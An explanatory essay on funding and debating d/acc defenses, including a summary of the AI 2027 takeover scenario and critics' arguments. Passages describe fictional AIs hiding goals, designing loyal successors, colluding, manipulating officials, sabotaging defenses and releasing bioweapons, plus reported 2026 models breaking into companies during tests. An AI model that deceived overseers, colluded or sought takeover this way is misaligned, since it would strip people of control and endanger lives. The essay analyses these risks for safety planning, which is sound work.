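Most of the known money for d/acc's biological defenses came from Shiba Inu, a dog-themed memecoin. Its creators had sent Buterin a huge quantity without being asked. In May 2021 he gave coins worth about $1 billion on paper to CryptoRelief, a fund that Sandeep Nailwal of the blockchain company Polygon had started the month before, during India's second wave of Covid. Selling that many coins at once would have pushed down the price, so the fund could not expect to raise the full amount.

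CryptoRelief returned $100 million to Buterin in January 2022 so that he could choose projects himself. In June 2023 it sent him another $90 million, and he added $10 million of his own, according to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*.

Balvi announced its first grants in May 2022. Benzinga (2022) reported that RaDVaC, the group behind the open-source nasal vaccine, received $2.5 million to continue its research, and that a project on germicidal ultraviolet light also received a grant. Balvi later gave $15 million to UC San Diego to found an institute for airborne disease, where researchers study how far pathogens travel and how temperature and humidity affect their survival.

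These grants have paid for useful research but do not appear to have produced a finished defense. RaDVaC published its vaccine recipe, which is still unproven, before Balvi existed. The San Diego institute may help engineers work out how much clean air a building needs, but someone else will have to pay for the equipment.

### Startups, residencies and promises

Entrepreneur First took a more commercial approach with its "def/acc" program. According to 80,000 Hours, participants would receive living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. In return, Entrepreneur First would get an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It would then spend another 12 weeks helping the founders prepare to raise money from outside investors.

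The offer showed that a professional investor expected some defensive technology to make money. But such investors need companies that grow quickly, and the easiest way to protect that growth is often a patent or customers who can't easily leave. The program therefore fits d/acc's goal of defense better than its goal of decentralization.

Buterin has yet to deliver most of his largest recent commitment. In 2026 he withdrew 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $45 million, to spend on open-source technology over several years. *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects* reports that the money will support secure hardware, private software and biotechnology. One recipient is Vensa, a philanthropic organization that wants to make open chips for security-critical uses. Buterin was paying for the work personally as the Ethereum Foundation entered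 a period of "mild austerity".

Some of the clearest examples of tools that were built and used come from temporary communities, where developers could test software on people living or meeting together. Zuzalu residents had Zupass, and at Edge City, an offshoot in Chiang Mai, people used an app called Cursive to find out which interests they shared without revealing the others. Buterin thinks cryptocurrency communities are good places for such tests because they share d/acc's values and are used to taking risks together. But a tool that works for enthusiasts at a conference may still be too awkward for everyone else to use.

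The Devcon d/acc day in 2024 mainly produced conversation. It included a half-hour panel with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024, *d/acc closing panel*). In his own account, Buterin praises the day for getting people from different fields interested in each other's work.

Most of the defenses that already protect large numbers of people came from large companies and governments, which didn't need to call the work d/acc. SpaceX built Starlink, X runs Community Notes, and DARPA paid for a contest in automatic bug repair.

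### Quadratic funding

Buterin would rather not leave these choices to a few big institutions, or to himself. Quadratic funding, which he helped develop, lets many small donors steer a sponsor's money. Each project gets a score based on its donations c₁, c₂ and so on:

score = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project's score is 10,000 if 100 people give it $1 each, but only 100 if one person gives it $100. The organizer divides a matching pool roughly in proportion to the scores, so a project with many small donors gets much more matching money than one that raised the same amount from a single donor.

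*GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports that 1,286 people donated $36,657 to 64 projects across two recent funding rounds for open-source software, and that the matching pool added $300,000. The average donor therefore gave less than $30 and directed about $233 in matching funds.

Because each donor matters so much, projects have good reason to spend time campaigning, and they also have reason to cheat. Someone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts raises a project's score from 100 to 10,000, so organizers have to check that donors are real people.

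Buterin accepts the common complaint that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest. Donors support applications they use and overlook the obscure code underneath. This is a particular problem for defense, because people rarely notice attacks that were prevented. Other open funding schemes have also struggled to tell projects apart. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a round on the platform Octant in which a dashboard of Ethereum statistics received as much as Protocol Guild, which represents the people who maintain Ethereum's core software.

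One alternative is to let experts reward work that has already proved useful, as the Ethereum-based network Optimism does. Buterin thinks this makes popularity matter less, but makes it more valuable to be friends with the experts.

### Deep funding, step by step

Buterin's latest attempt is *deep funding*, which tries to stretch a small amount of careful human judgment over a large number of projects. It starts from the observation that people are bad at putting a value on something in isolation. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Comparing two similar things is easier. The original design works as follows:

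1. Organizers map the projects that matter to some goal, such as Ethereum's success, and the other software that each project relies on.
2. Jurors compare a small random sample of pairs. They say which project contributed more to the goal, and how many times more.
3. Anyone can submit an AI model that gives every project a share of the credit.
4. Organizers compare the models with the jurors' answers, including some that the modelers have not seen. The best model, or the best-fitting blend of several, sets the payments.

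Suppose there is $100,000 to divide among a compiler, a code library and a dashboard. Jurors have said publicly that the compiler is worth 4 times as much as the library. They have also judged the library to be worth 3 times as much as the dashboard, but the organizers withhold that answer to use as a test.

| | Compiler | Library | Dashboard | Compiler ÷ library | Library ÷ dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
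| Model 1 | 60% | 15% | 25% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 3.5 | 2 |
| Jurors | – | – | – | 4 | 3 (hidden) |

One way to score the models is to take the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios and square it. Logarithms treat "three times too high" and "three times too low" as equally bad. On the hidden question, the errors are

Model 1: (ln 0.6 − ln 3)² = 2.59

Model 2: (ln 2 − ln 3)² = 0.16

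Model 2 wins, even though Model 1 matched the public answer exactly. The compiler gets $70,000, the library $20,000 and the dashboard $10,000. No juror compared the compiler with the dashboard, so the 7-to-1 ratio between them comes entirely from the model.

Part of the money can then go to the software that the compiler relies on. If jurors decide that 80% of the compiler's value is its own work, the compiler project keeps $56,000 and passes on the other $14,000. Deep funding can therefore reach crucial code whose author has never campaigned for money.

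### What the trials found

Buterin put up the first $250,000. Gitcoin says $170,000 of this was for open-source projects and $80,000 was for model prizes. In a late 2025 trial, modelers submitted 30 entries, and the winning entry divided money among 45 pieces of Ethereum software, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

The AI was often simple. One entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* used only the jurors' answers and the scoring formula, with no outside information about the projects, because they feared a complicated model would fit noise instead of real patterns.

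Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors comparing two projects disagreed 40% of the time about which was more valuable, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. They also exaggerated. Their median answer was that one project was worth 5 times as much as the other, but the values that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. That answer helped give Solidity about a quarter of the money, and the juror had no way of seeing this.

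A more basic problem, according to David Gasquez, who has competed in these contests, is that the formula for combining the jurors' answers greatly affects who gets paid, and there is no agreed way to choose it. He also points out in *Deep Funding* that nobody has defined success. A model can predict the jurors perfectly and still send money to the wrong projects if the jurors are wrong.

*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes an earlier contest in which 11 models tried to predict the results of a $1.5 million grant round before it began. Gasquez's model won with an error score of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. But some of the most useful predictors were how many people had donated to a project before and how much online attention it was getting. The models had learned to predict which projects would be popular, which doesn't mean they could allocate the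 money better than the round did.

The organizers have since added a prediction market, partly because entrants to a contest could submit many models and hope that one did well by chance. Traders buy tokens that pay out according to the share of credit jurors eventually give each project, and the prices determine the grants. Of ten modelers who received money to trade with in the trial, five made a profit and three lost a little.

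A project could buy its own tokens to push up its grant. The organizers almost welcome this, since other traders can profit by betting against the project. But the project also collects the grant. In a $350,000 round, one extra percentage point adds $3,500, so the project profits if it loses less than that on the trades. Gasquez worries about last-minute manipulation, when other traders have little time to respond.

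That larger round covers 98 pieces of software, including deep funding's own. Niemerg built a better app for it, with AI summaries of each project, which jurors loved. Another AI system sorted through 13,099 listed dependencies for about $10 to $15, and maintainers said it nearly always identified the most important ones. But after about three months, only around 20 jurors had finished the whole process. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation and suggested requiring projects to supply a juror before they can receive money. One modeler in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found the jurors' answers even sparser and weaker than before.

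The app also shows jurors an AI's opinion of each pair. Niemerg based those opinions on a ranking by Gasquez and instructed the AI to depart from it less than 10% of the time. This may help a juror who is unsure, but it makes the jury a less independent test. If the AI's opinions sway jurors, a model that resembles Gasquez's ranking will look more accurate than it is.

The process is expensive for the amount it distributes. *Gitcoin OSS Domain* budgets $80,000 to work out how to divide the $350,000, although $30,000 of that budget is to get trading started, and most of that $30,000 may be recovered.

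### One donor and one community

Buterin himself promised half of the $350,000 round. He has also had about $200 million, from the Shiba Inu windfall and his own money, to direct toward pandemic defenses, more than 500 times the size of the round. The decentralized methods are still small experiments within a program that depends heavily on Buterin's choices.

Relying on a wealthy donor such as Vitalik Buterin contradicts d/acc's commitment to decentralization less than it may seem. A donor can't force anyone to use a vaccine, and an openly published recipe remains available if the donor loses interest. Someone also has to fund work before it has broad support, and Buterin was willing to pay for research on indoor air, which would probably have done badly in a popular vote. But he decides which dangers get attention, and applicants for his funding have good reason not to criticize him.

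Deep funding still gives a few people considerable power. A three-person committee decides which jurors' answers count, and two of its members come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose software is a candidate for the money.

Relying on cryptocurrency adds a financial risk because the main funders tend to run short at the same time. Gitcoin closed its business unit in mid-2025 and has operated on minimal resources since. The Ethereum Foundation has also been cutting back. A reader of the 2025 contest's results asked whether any funder wanted such predictions and was told that "the funding spigots have run dry".

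The source of funding also affects what gets built. Ethereum's users have a direct interest in secure wallets and correct code, and every recipient in the deep funding trials has been Ethereum software. Deep funding suits software because a computer can list what each program relies on. Nobody has a similar list for a clean-air trial or a vaccine factory, and the people who would gain most from those may never own any cryptocurrency. Health insurers, employers and governments already bear much of the cost of disease, so they are more natural long-term funders. Their money would also make the program less dependent on Buterin. If he left, RaDVaC's vaccine recipe would stay online, but there might be nobody to pay for testing it.

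## Could the defenses hold against superhuman AI within a few years?

Even with enough money, many defenses would take years to build and spread, and superhuman AI may arrive sooner. Buterin called this the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay. Critics concerned with AI safety told him that his program would make sense if strong AI were half a century away. But they expected artificial general intelligence in about three years and superintelligence three years later, so they argued that people would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin accepted that superintelligence might take five years or fifty. He proposed ways to delay it, but only as temporary measures while people built the defenses.

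### No second attempt

Another objection is that people had years to notice and respond to the problems that Buterin cited as grounds for optimism, but would not have that long to correct their mistake if a superintelligence seized power. In 2023 he described a pattern in which one version of our technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, as with smog, acid rain and the ozone hole. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy ozone, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040, more than 50 years after the protocol was signed.

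The ozone case does include some foresight, since the warning came 11 years before anyone reported the hole, and the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing these gases in 1978. But governments agreed on worldwide limits only after the harm was visible, whereas a worldwide response to a hostile superintelligence would have to come before the harm.

### How AI takes over in *AI 2027*

The most detailed argument about these objections concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone.

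A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research. By September 2027 its best model, Agent-4, has developed goals of its own and is hiding them. Researchers find evidence of this, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. By December, powerful politicians and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day. In the story, December is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of staying in control.

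In 2028 Agent-5 directs the building of robot factories and secretly reaches an understanding with the leading Chinese AI. The next year, both countries replace their systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill most of the survivors.

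People therefore lose control about two and a half years before the AI releases any weapon. Better air filters might save lives in 2030 but would not change the committee's vote in 2027.

*AI 2027* uses that date because 2027 was forecast as the single most likely year for AI to become superhuman. The median forecasts were somewhat later.

### Would the attack work?

Buterin expected AI to take longer than in the AI 2027 scenario, but he mostly didn't dispute its dates. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he argued that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. He thought a world that could do that could also defend itself much better against a plague.

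He estimated that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he thought would stop even measles. The result depends heavily on the first two numbers. Germicidal ultraviolet light might reduce airborne spread by only 30%, the low end of the Founders Pledge range, and the tests behind the warnings might miss a new pathogen.

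| Assumptions | Total reduction | Reproduction number for a disease that starts at 3 | Reproduction number for a disease that starts at 15, like measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's figures | 18-fold | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Clean air cuts spread by only 30% | 6.4-fold | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| Tests miss the pathogen | 6-fold | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 2.1-fold | 1.4 | 7 |

A disease like the original strain of Covid would die out under any of the first three sets of assumptions, but one as contagious as measles would die out only under Buterin's. An attacker with drones could also spray a pathogen in thousands of places, so the pathogen would not need to spread well from person to person.

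Buterin's argument relied heavily on detecting the attack early. Machines that continually sequence genetic material from the air could reveal an unknown virus while it was still spreading quietly. He also imagined a wearable device that makes and injects a treatment as soon as its owner is infected. He admitted that his argument did not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. But he thought neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in the scenario.

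He repeated his view that software security will eventually favor defenders. The scenario involves 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI, thinking 2,400 times faster than people. He argued that if they could not write code that keeps an attacker out of a critical system, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes. This is a good argument that secure code is possible, but it does not show that anyone would write it for the defenders, because in the scenario the copies work for the attacker.

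Buterin's answer to super-persuasion is to give people AI assistants that run on their own devices and act in their interests. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors on a user's phone. Buterin doubted that everyone would have a good assistant in time, but thought it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

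This may not work against the kind of persuasion in *AI 2027*, which deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 wins trust through ordinary lobbying and excellent advice, and *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. An assistant that looks for lies might find very few in any one conversation.

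### When partial defense is enough

Buterin argued that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI from attacking if it already held a powerful position. He did not claim that people would win a biological war against a superintelligence.

Suppose an AI values complete control at 100 and its present position at 90, and would lose everything if an attack failed. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%, so even fairly weak defenses might deter it. But if it expects people to shut it down soon, its present position may be worth only 10, and it should attack if its chance is above 10%. Deterrence therefore works less well the less an AI values its present position. An AI that is deterred today may also wait until its chances improve, as Consensus-1 does in the scenario.

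Buterin recognized that an AI could combine several kinds of attack. For his defenses to protect more than a small group of enthusiasts, he said, three conditions must hold:

- Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security.
- The AI must be unable to hack their defenses and disable them all at once.
- The AI must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

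If each condition had a 70% chance of holding and the conditions were independent, the chance of all three holding would be about 34%. In practice, one failure could easily cause another. An AI that controlled what people read could persuade governments to put it in charge of the police.

Buterin still wanted to slow progress toward superintelligence, make AI companies more open about their work and train AI to behave well. But he thought it was dangerous to help one company or country get far ahead, because defense is least realistic when nobody else can keep up with the leader. He also wanted more defenses that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves", such as universal surveillance, which a hostile AI could take over and use as a weapon.

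He called these arguments speculative and said nobody should treat them as near-certain.

### Who has the second-best AI?

Buterin's case assumes that an AI nearly as capable as the strongest one will work for people, and that they will have enough time and freedom to use it. This assumption is clearest in his discussion of air filters, where he wrote that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the "second-strongest AI" can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. Most of his critics rejected some part of this assumption.

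*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts the essay on the forum LessWrong and answers it point by point. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's lead author, rejects the premise that people would have a loyal AI. In the scenario's darker ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. The Chinese company has a strong model, but it raced just as recklessly and its model is hostile too. Smaller companies have merged with the leaders or gone out of business.

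Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued that if the best AIs are allied against people, they could fail to develop a crucial defense or provide a poor version of it. Even having hundreds of AI companies might not prevent this, because they would train their models with similar methods and data.

The researcher Tom Davidson thought such sabotage might be easier to catch. Employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have experts write a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that threatened its plans, and people would never agree on whether this was suspicious. He granted that the situation would be different if everyone at the company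 distrusted the AI and wanted the defenses, but in his scenario the company's leaders trust it.

They also disagreed about how close behind the second-best AI must be. Kokotajlo thought a six-month gap would probably be fatal. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected making an AI trustworthy to set a company back more than that. Davidson thought six months seemed fine, because a takeover and the defenses against it would both depend on physical construction that takes years.

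Davidson's argument is strong where an AI needs robots and factories to win, but much weaker where it could win through politics. In *AI 2027*, the last month in which people might have kept control comes only about three months after Agent-4 arrives, and the AI builds no army in that time.

Having several powerful AIs could also help less than Buterin hoped. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought that if all of them were hostile to human interests, they might cooperate to overthrow people and share the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead, since one AI could expose the others and people could offer it contracts that courts would enforce. Finnveden supported making such offers but doubted that people would promise enough, or could always tell which AI was lying. Davidson eventually accepted that superintelligent AIs would become good at making deals,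 but that people might well not.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that no real deal was possible, because people could not enforce it and an AI would sabotage any tools it gave them for checking whether it was keeping its word. Even if the AI supplied a mathematical proof, it might be exploiting a flaw in the proof checker. This is a reason to use a small checker that people have examined thoroughly in advance, but no one can be sure it has no flaws.

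Military power is another problem. Kokotajlo pointed out that protecting France's power grid from hackers would not be enough if France had to fight an army of robots from American and Chinese factories. Buterin's condition about local control partly answers this, because it rules out a single AI running every army. Finnveden suggested that governments could have different companies supply AI to different military units, though the AIs might still collude.

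Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that a real takeover would be messier than the one in his own scenario and might look more like a war than a single clean strike. He also shared Buterin's worry about giving one AI unrivaled power. But he thought armor was not always practical, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than giving everyone body armor. For superintelligence, he thought the most powerful AIs had to be trustworthy.

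He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted that Buterin would find it hard to explain who builds the protective assistants. By the time anyone could build them, the hostile AI might already be undermining them.

### A scenario with a trustworthy rival

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later story written with Kokotajlo's team, includes something close to the rival AI that Buterin assumed. Two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain as 2027 begins, and one of them develops Elara-3, which really does serve people. The government orders Agent-4 shut down, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy, and that copy has secretly joined forces with China's leading AI. Agent-4 then offers itself to dozens of governments and gains control of weapons in some of them.

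The two hostile AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning countries against each other. They threaten war and biological attacks, then agree to a settlement. People keep the Earth, but the hostile AIs get three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Enforcing the settlement initially requires shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, which severely disrupts the economy.

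This is fiction, and it also makes AI slightly easier to align and the American government somewhat more competent. Still, people do much better once the story includes a capable rival they can trust. The story also suggests another use for d/acc. If people had clean air, good vaccines and secure weapons systems, the hostile AIs' threats would be less frightening, and people could hold out for better terms.

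### How fast is AI moving?

When Buterin wrote his reply, the length of software tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling about every seven months. He calculated that if this continued, AI could do the equivalent of a whole human career by the mid-2030s. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a later LessWrong post, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models. AI could complete tasks of about two hours in mid-2025, and reaching a career of 80,000 working hours would take roughly 15 more doublings. That is nearly nine years at the older rate, or about four and a half at the newer one.

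These measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and may depend on which tasks it chooses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that progress is becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

In November 2026 METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about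 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

Small differences in these figures could greatly change how much time defenders have. Suppose superintelligence requires ten more years of progress at the old pace. It would arrive in about seven years at 1.4 times that pace, and in five years at twice that pace. If the pace has already doubled and continues to double every year, it would arrive in about two years and two months.

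Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's result is several months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*. He says that, by a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people. The comparison with *AI 2027* is rough because the scenario's figures for faster research count only better algorithms, while METR measured improvement from all causes. Rapid progress on well-specified tasks also may not carry over to messier ones, such as running a government. But the evidence of late 2026 makes it unwise to plan on having decades.

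### How fast can defenses spread?

Buterin can fairly reply that faster AI helps defenders too. AI has already made software flaws much quicker to find. But most defenses have at least one slow step that a better model does little to shorten.

| Defense | Time it takes to spread | Main reason for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs for known software flaws | About 55 days for organizations to fix half of those that attackers use | Testing and interruptions to work |
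| New cryptography | About nine years, under the US order of June 2026 | Finding and replacing old systems |
| A new vaccine | Eleven months to authorization for Covid, then another year to reach just over half the world's people | Trials, manufacturing and distribution |
| Portable air filters | A few days in one building, once the owner has bought them | Cost and supply |
| Built-in air systems | About 15 years, if owners wait for old equipment to wear out | Construction and cost |

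Governments could shorten several of these delays in an emergency. They could pay building owners to replace air systems early, or approve vaccine designs in advance. Even in *AI 2027*, though, new medicines move through the FDA at a speed that is unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow", while robot factories grow faster because governments waive the rules for them. If governments waived rules for factories but not for defenses, AI would widen the gap.

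People also have to want the protection. One commenter, Viliam, guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare for a biological attack, and suggested that an AI could make preparation seem foolish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions they developed while using chatbots. He noted that even Covid had not led governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in defenses before the next disaster.

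If only a few years are left, it makes sense to start with defenses that people can install quickly. Portable filters, stored masks and verified code for the most important systems could all be in place within three years, while a plan that requires rebuilding most of the world's buildings would take longer.

### Human attackers and hostile superintelligence

The case for building defenses quickly is strongest when the attacker is a person. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus still has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and avoid the police. They do not run the drug regulator or advise the president, and the defenders will usually have more money and better AI. Partial protection is also worth having, because halving the spread of a disease saves lives even if it does not stop the outbreak. The possibility that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years is therefore a reason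 to build these defenses sooner rather than give up on them.

A hostile superintelligence could bypass or sabotage the defenses. DNA screening might stop a person from ordering a dangerous sequence, but it would do little against an AI that ran its own laboratories. An AI that wrote the world's security software could build in a backdoor for itself. The defenses most likely to survive are those that people finish and check before they have to trust such a system, or those that do not depend on AI. For example, an air filter installed in 2026 will still clean the air in 2030, though it does not protect against other threats such as drones.

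Some AI systems fall between these cases because they misbehave but are not powerful enough to take over, like the models that broke into outside companies during security tests in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, although they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Secure computers could contain a system like this while its developers studied what went wrong. If the developers understood the failure before training a successor, people would have some practice before they faced a system that allowed no second attempt.

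## What would the program do to slow dangerous AI?

In January 2025, Buterin considered two kinds of regulation that could gain time for building the defenses. His first choice was legal liability, which makes people pay for the harm AI causes. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would choose a *soft pause*, the ability to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years.

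### Two problems with AI rules

Buterin worried that most regulation fits current technology too closely. His example was SB-1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Buterin disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open source, since even Meta's open-weight Llama 3 was probably below the threshold.

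He came to see the threshold as the weakness. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best of its time, and put the training cost at about $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, but it is far below $100 million. With newer models such as OpenAI's o1, costs were also shifting from training to the computing used to answer questions, which a limit on training costs would miss.

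Buterin also worried that safety rules normally exempt the military and companies that work closely with it. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Buterin thought militaries were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, because their record with biological research shows that they will do frightening things and make mistakes. In 1979, for example, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

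### Who should pay for the harm?

Liability avoids the first problem because courts assess the damage, whatever kind of AI caused it. It does little about the second, as Buterin admitted, because armies are largely above the law.

Buterin considered liability for users, for deployers who offer AI as a service, and for developers who build it. He thought user liability gave people the best incentives, because the user decides what the AI does. Someone who might have to pay for an agent's mistakes has reason to prefer a tool that regularly checks with them. He also feared that holding deployers or developers liable would push companies to keep their models secret, demand identity documents or shut out large regions of the world.

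The usual objection is that a user may be poor or anonymous, leaving nobody to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replied that a developer's average customer has enough money to fear a lawsuit, so developers would still want to sell safe products. But the customers to worry about are people like terrorists, who won't choose a model for its low legal risk.

Buterin therefore accepted some liability for deployers and developers, who usually have more money and a lot of influence over safety. He described this as a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but those who keep control must use part of it, say 20%, for society's purposes. One drawback is that a developer could reduce its liability by publishing a dangerous model's weights. Buterin thought this gap in liability was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. But the best open-weight models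 are only about six months behind closed ones, so the gap would soon include models that can do whatever closed models can do today.

### Making insecure equipment expensive

Buterin's most original suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, perhaps by hacking it, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Many owners underinvest in security because other people bear most of the damage.

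Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an AI takes over a company's servers. A takeover would cost the company $1 million and other people $50 million. Better security costs $200,000 a year and lowers the chance to 0.2%.

| Company's position | Expected saving per year | Worth paying $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Not liable for harm to others | $8,000 | No |
| Liable and able to pay in full | $408,000 | Yes |
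| Liable, but bankrupt after losing $5 million | $40,000 | No |

Liability works well for the company that can pay, but it barely changes the choice of the one that would go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance could help. If we ignore the insurer's own costs, it could charge $500,000 a year to cover the $50 million, or $100,000 if the company had better security. The company would then save $400,000 a year, which is more than the security costs.

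It would still have to spend $300,000 a year in total, which might close a small clinic. Small operators might instead move their systems to Amazon or Microsoft, which can spread the cost of security over many customers. That may well be safer, but it would give a few companies more control over the world's computing. A gentler rule would hold owners liable only if they neglected reasonable precautions, such as installing patches. Courts would have to decide what is reasonable, but a careful clinic would not be ruined by liability for an attack it could not have stopped.

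No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, and there might be no court left to hear the case. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. If an AI causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but only if small accidents come before a catastrophe.

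Equipment liability is more useful when the attacker is anonymous, because a hacked server has an owner even if nobody can find the hacker. It works badly when the damage comes from many cheap devices. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, and attackers used them to knock major websites offline. Suing every household would have been pointless. The manufacturers had sold many of the devices with standard passwords and were much better placed to prevent the attack. A European Union directive that applies from 9 December 2026 lets people claim compensation from manufacturers for some kinds of harm caused by defective software, including by missing security updates.

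Owners might also hide break-ins to avoid lawsuits, which would leave others without a warning. Lower penalties for prompt reporting would reduce that temptation.

Buterin saw Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a similar way to encourage info defense. But he warned against imposing liability everywhere, because small innovators benefit from not fearing lawsuits.

### How the soft pause would work

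The soft pause relies on hardware rather than lawsuits. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The process might work like this:

1. The trusted chip stores the public keys of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no ties to a military.
2. Each week, every body publishes a signed message that allows AI hardware to run for another week.
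3. The chip checks all three signatures and keeps the hardware running.
4. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops when the current week ends.

A body starts a pause when it stops signing. Buterin thought the mere ability to do this would do developers little harm until a critical moment. If near-superintelligent AI then began to do things that risked a catastrophe, people could use the pause to prepare. He thought one year of wartime-style effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

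The same signatures work on every device, which makes it hard to exempt a favored company or army. In many earlier designs for controlling chips, including one James Petrie published in 2024 for enforcing export controls, a regulator would instead license chips individually. The three bodies could still conspire to give an army secret signatures. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that each chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain, where anyone else could use them too.

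Buterin wanted the limits to apply equally to everyone, unlike export controls, which are based on trusting one side but not the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits on its AI hardware. Buterin thought this strategy could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralized power.

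He settled for a cut of 90 to 99% because a complete cut would require kill switches in laptops or harsh measures against small countries that refused to join. He also thought the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer hardware. That protection is weak, since most phones and laptops already go online every day.

### When one signer refuses

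Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start, because no single government can keep the hardware running by controlling one body. It also makes an unnecessary pause more likely. Suppose the three bodies act independently. Each has a 2% chance in a given year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as a hack, a political dispute or an attempt at blackmail, and a 60% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency.

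| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of an unnecessary stop in a year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 5.9% | 94% |
| Two of three | Less than 0.2% | 65% |

Under the stricter rule, the world would face an unnecessary shutdown about once every 17 years. That may be acceptable for the sake of stopping a hostile AI, but hospitals and power companies that relied on AI would need a way to manage without it. Governments would also be tempted to replace an official who had stopped the world's data centers by mistake.

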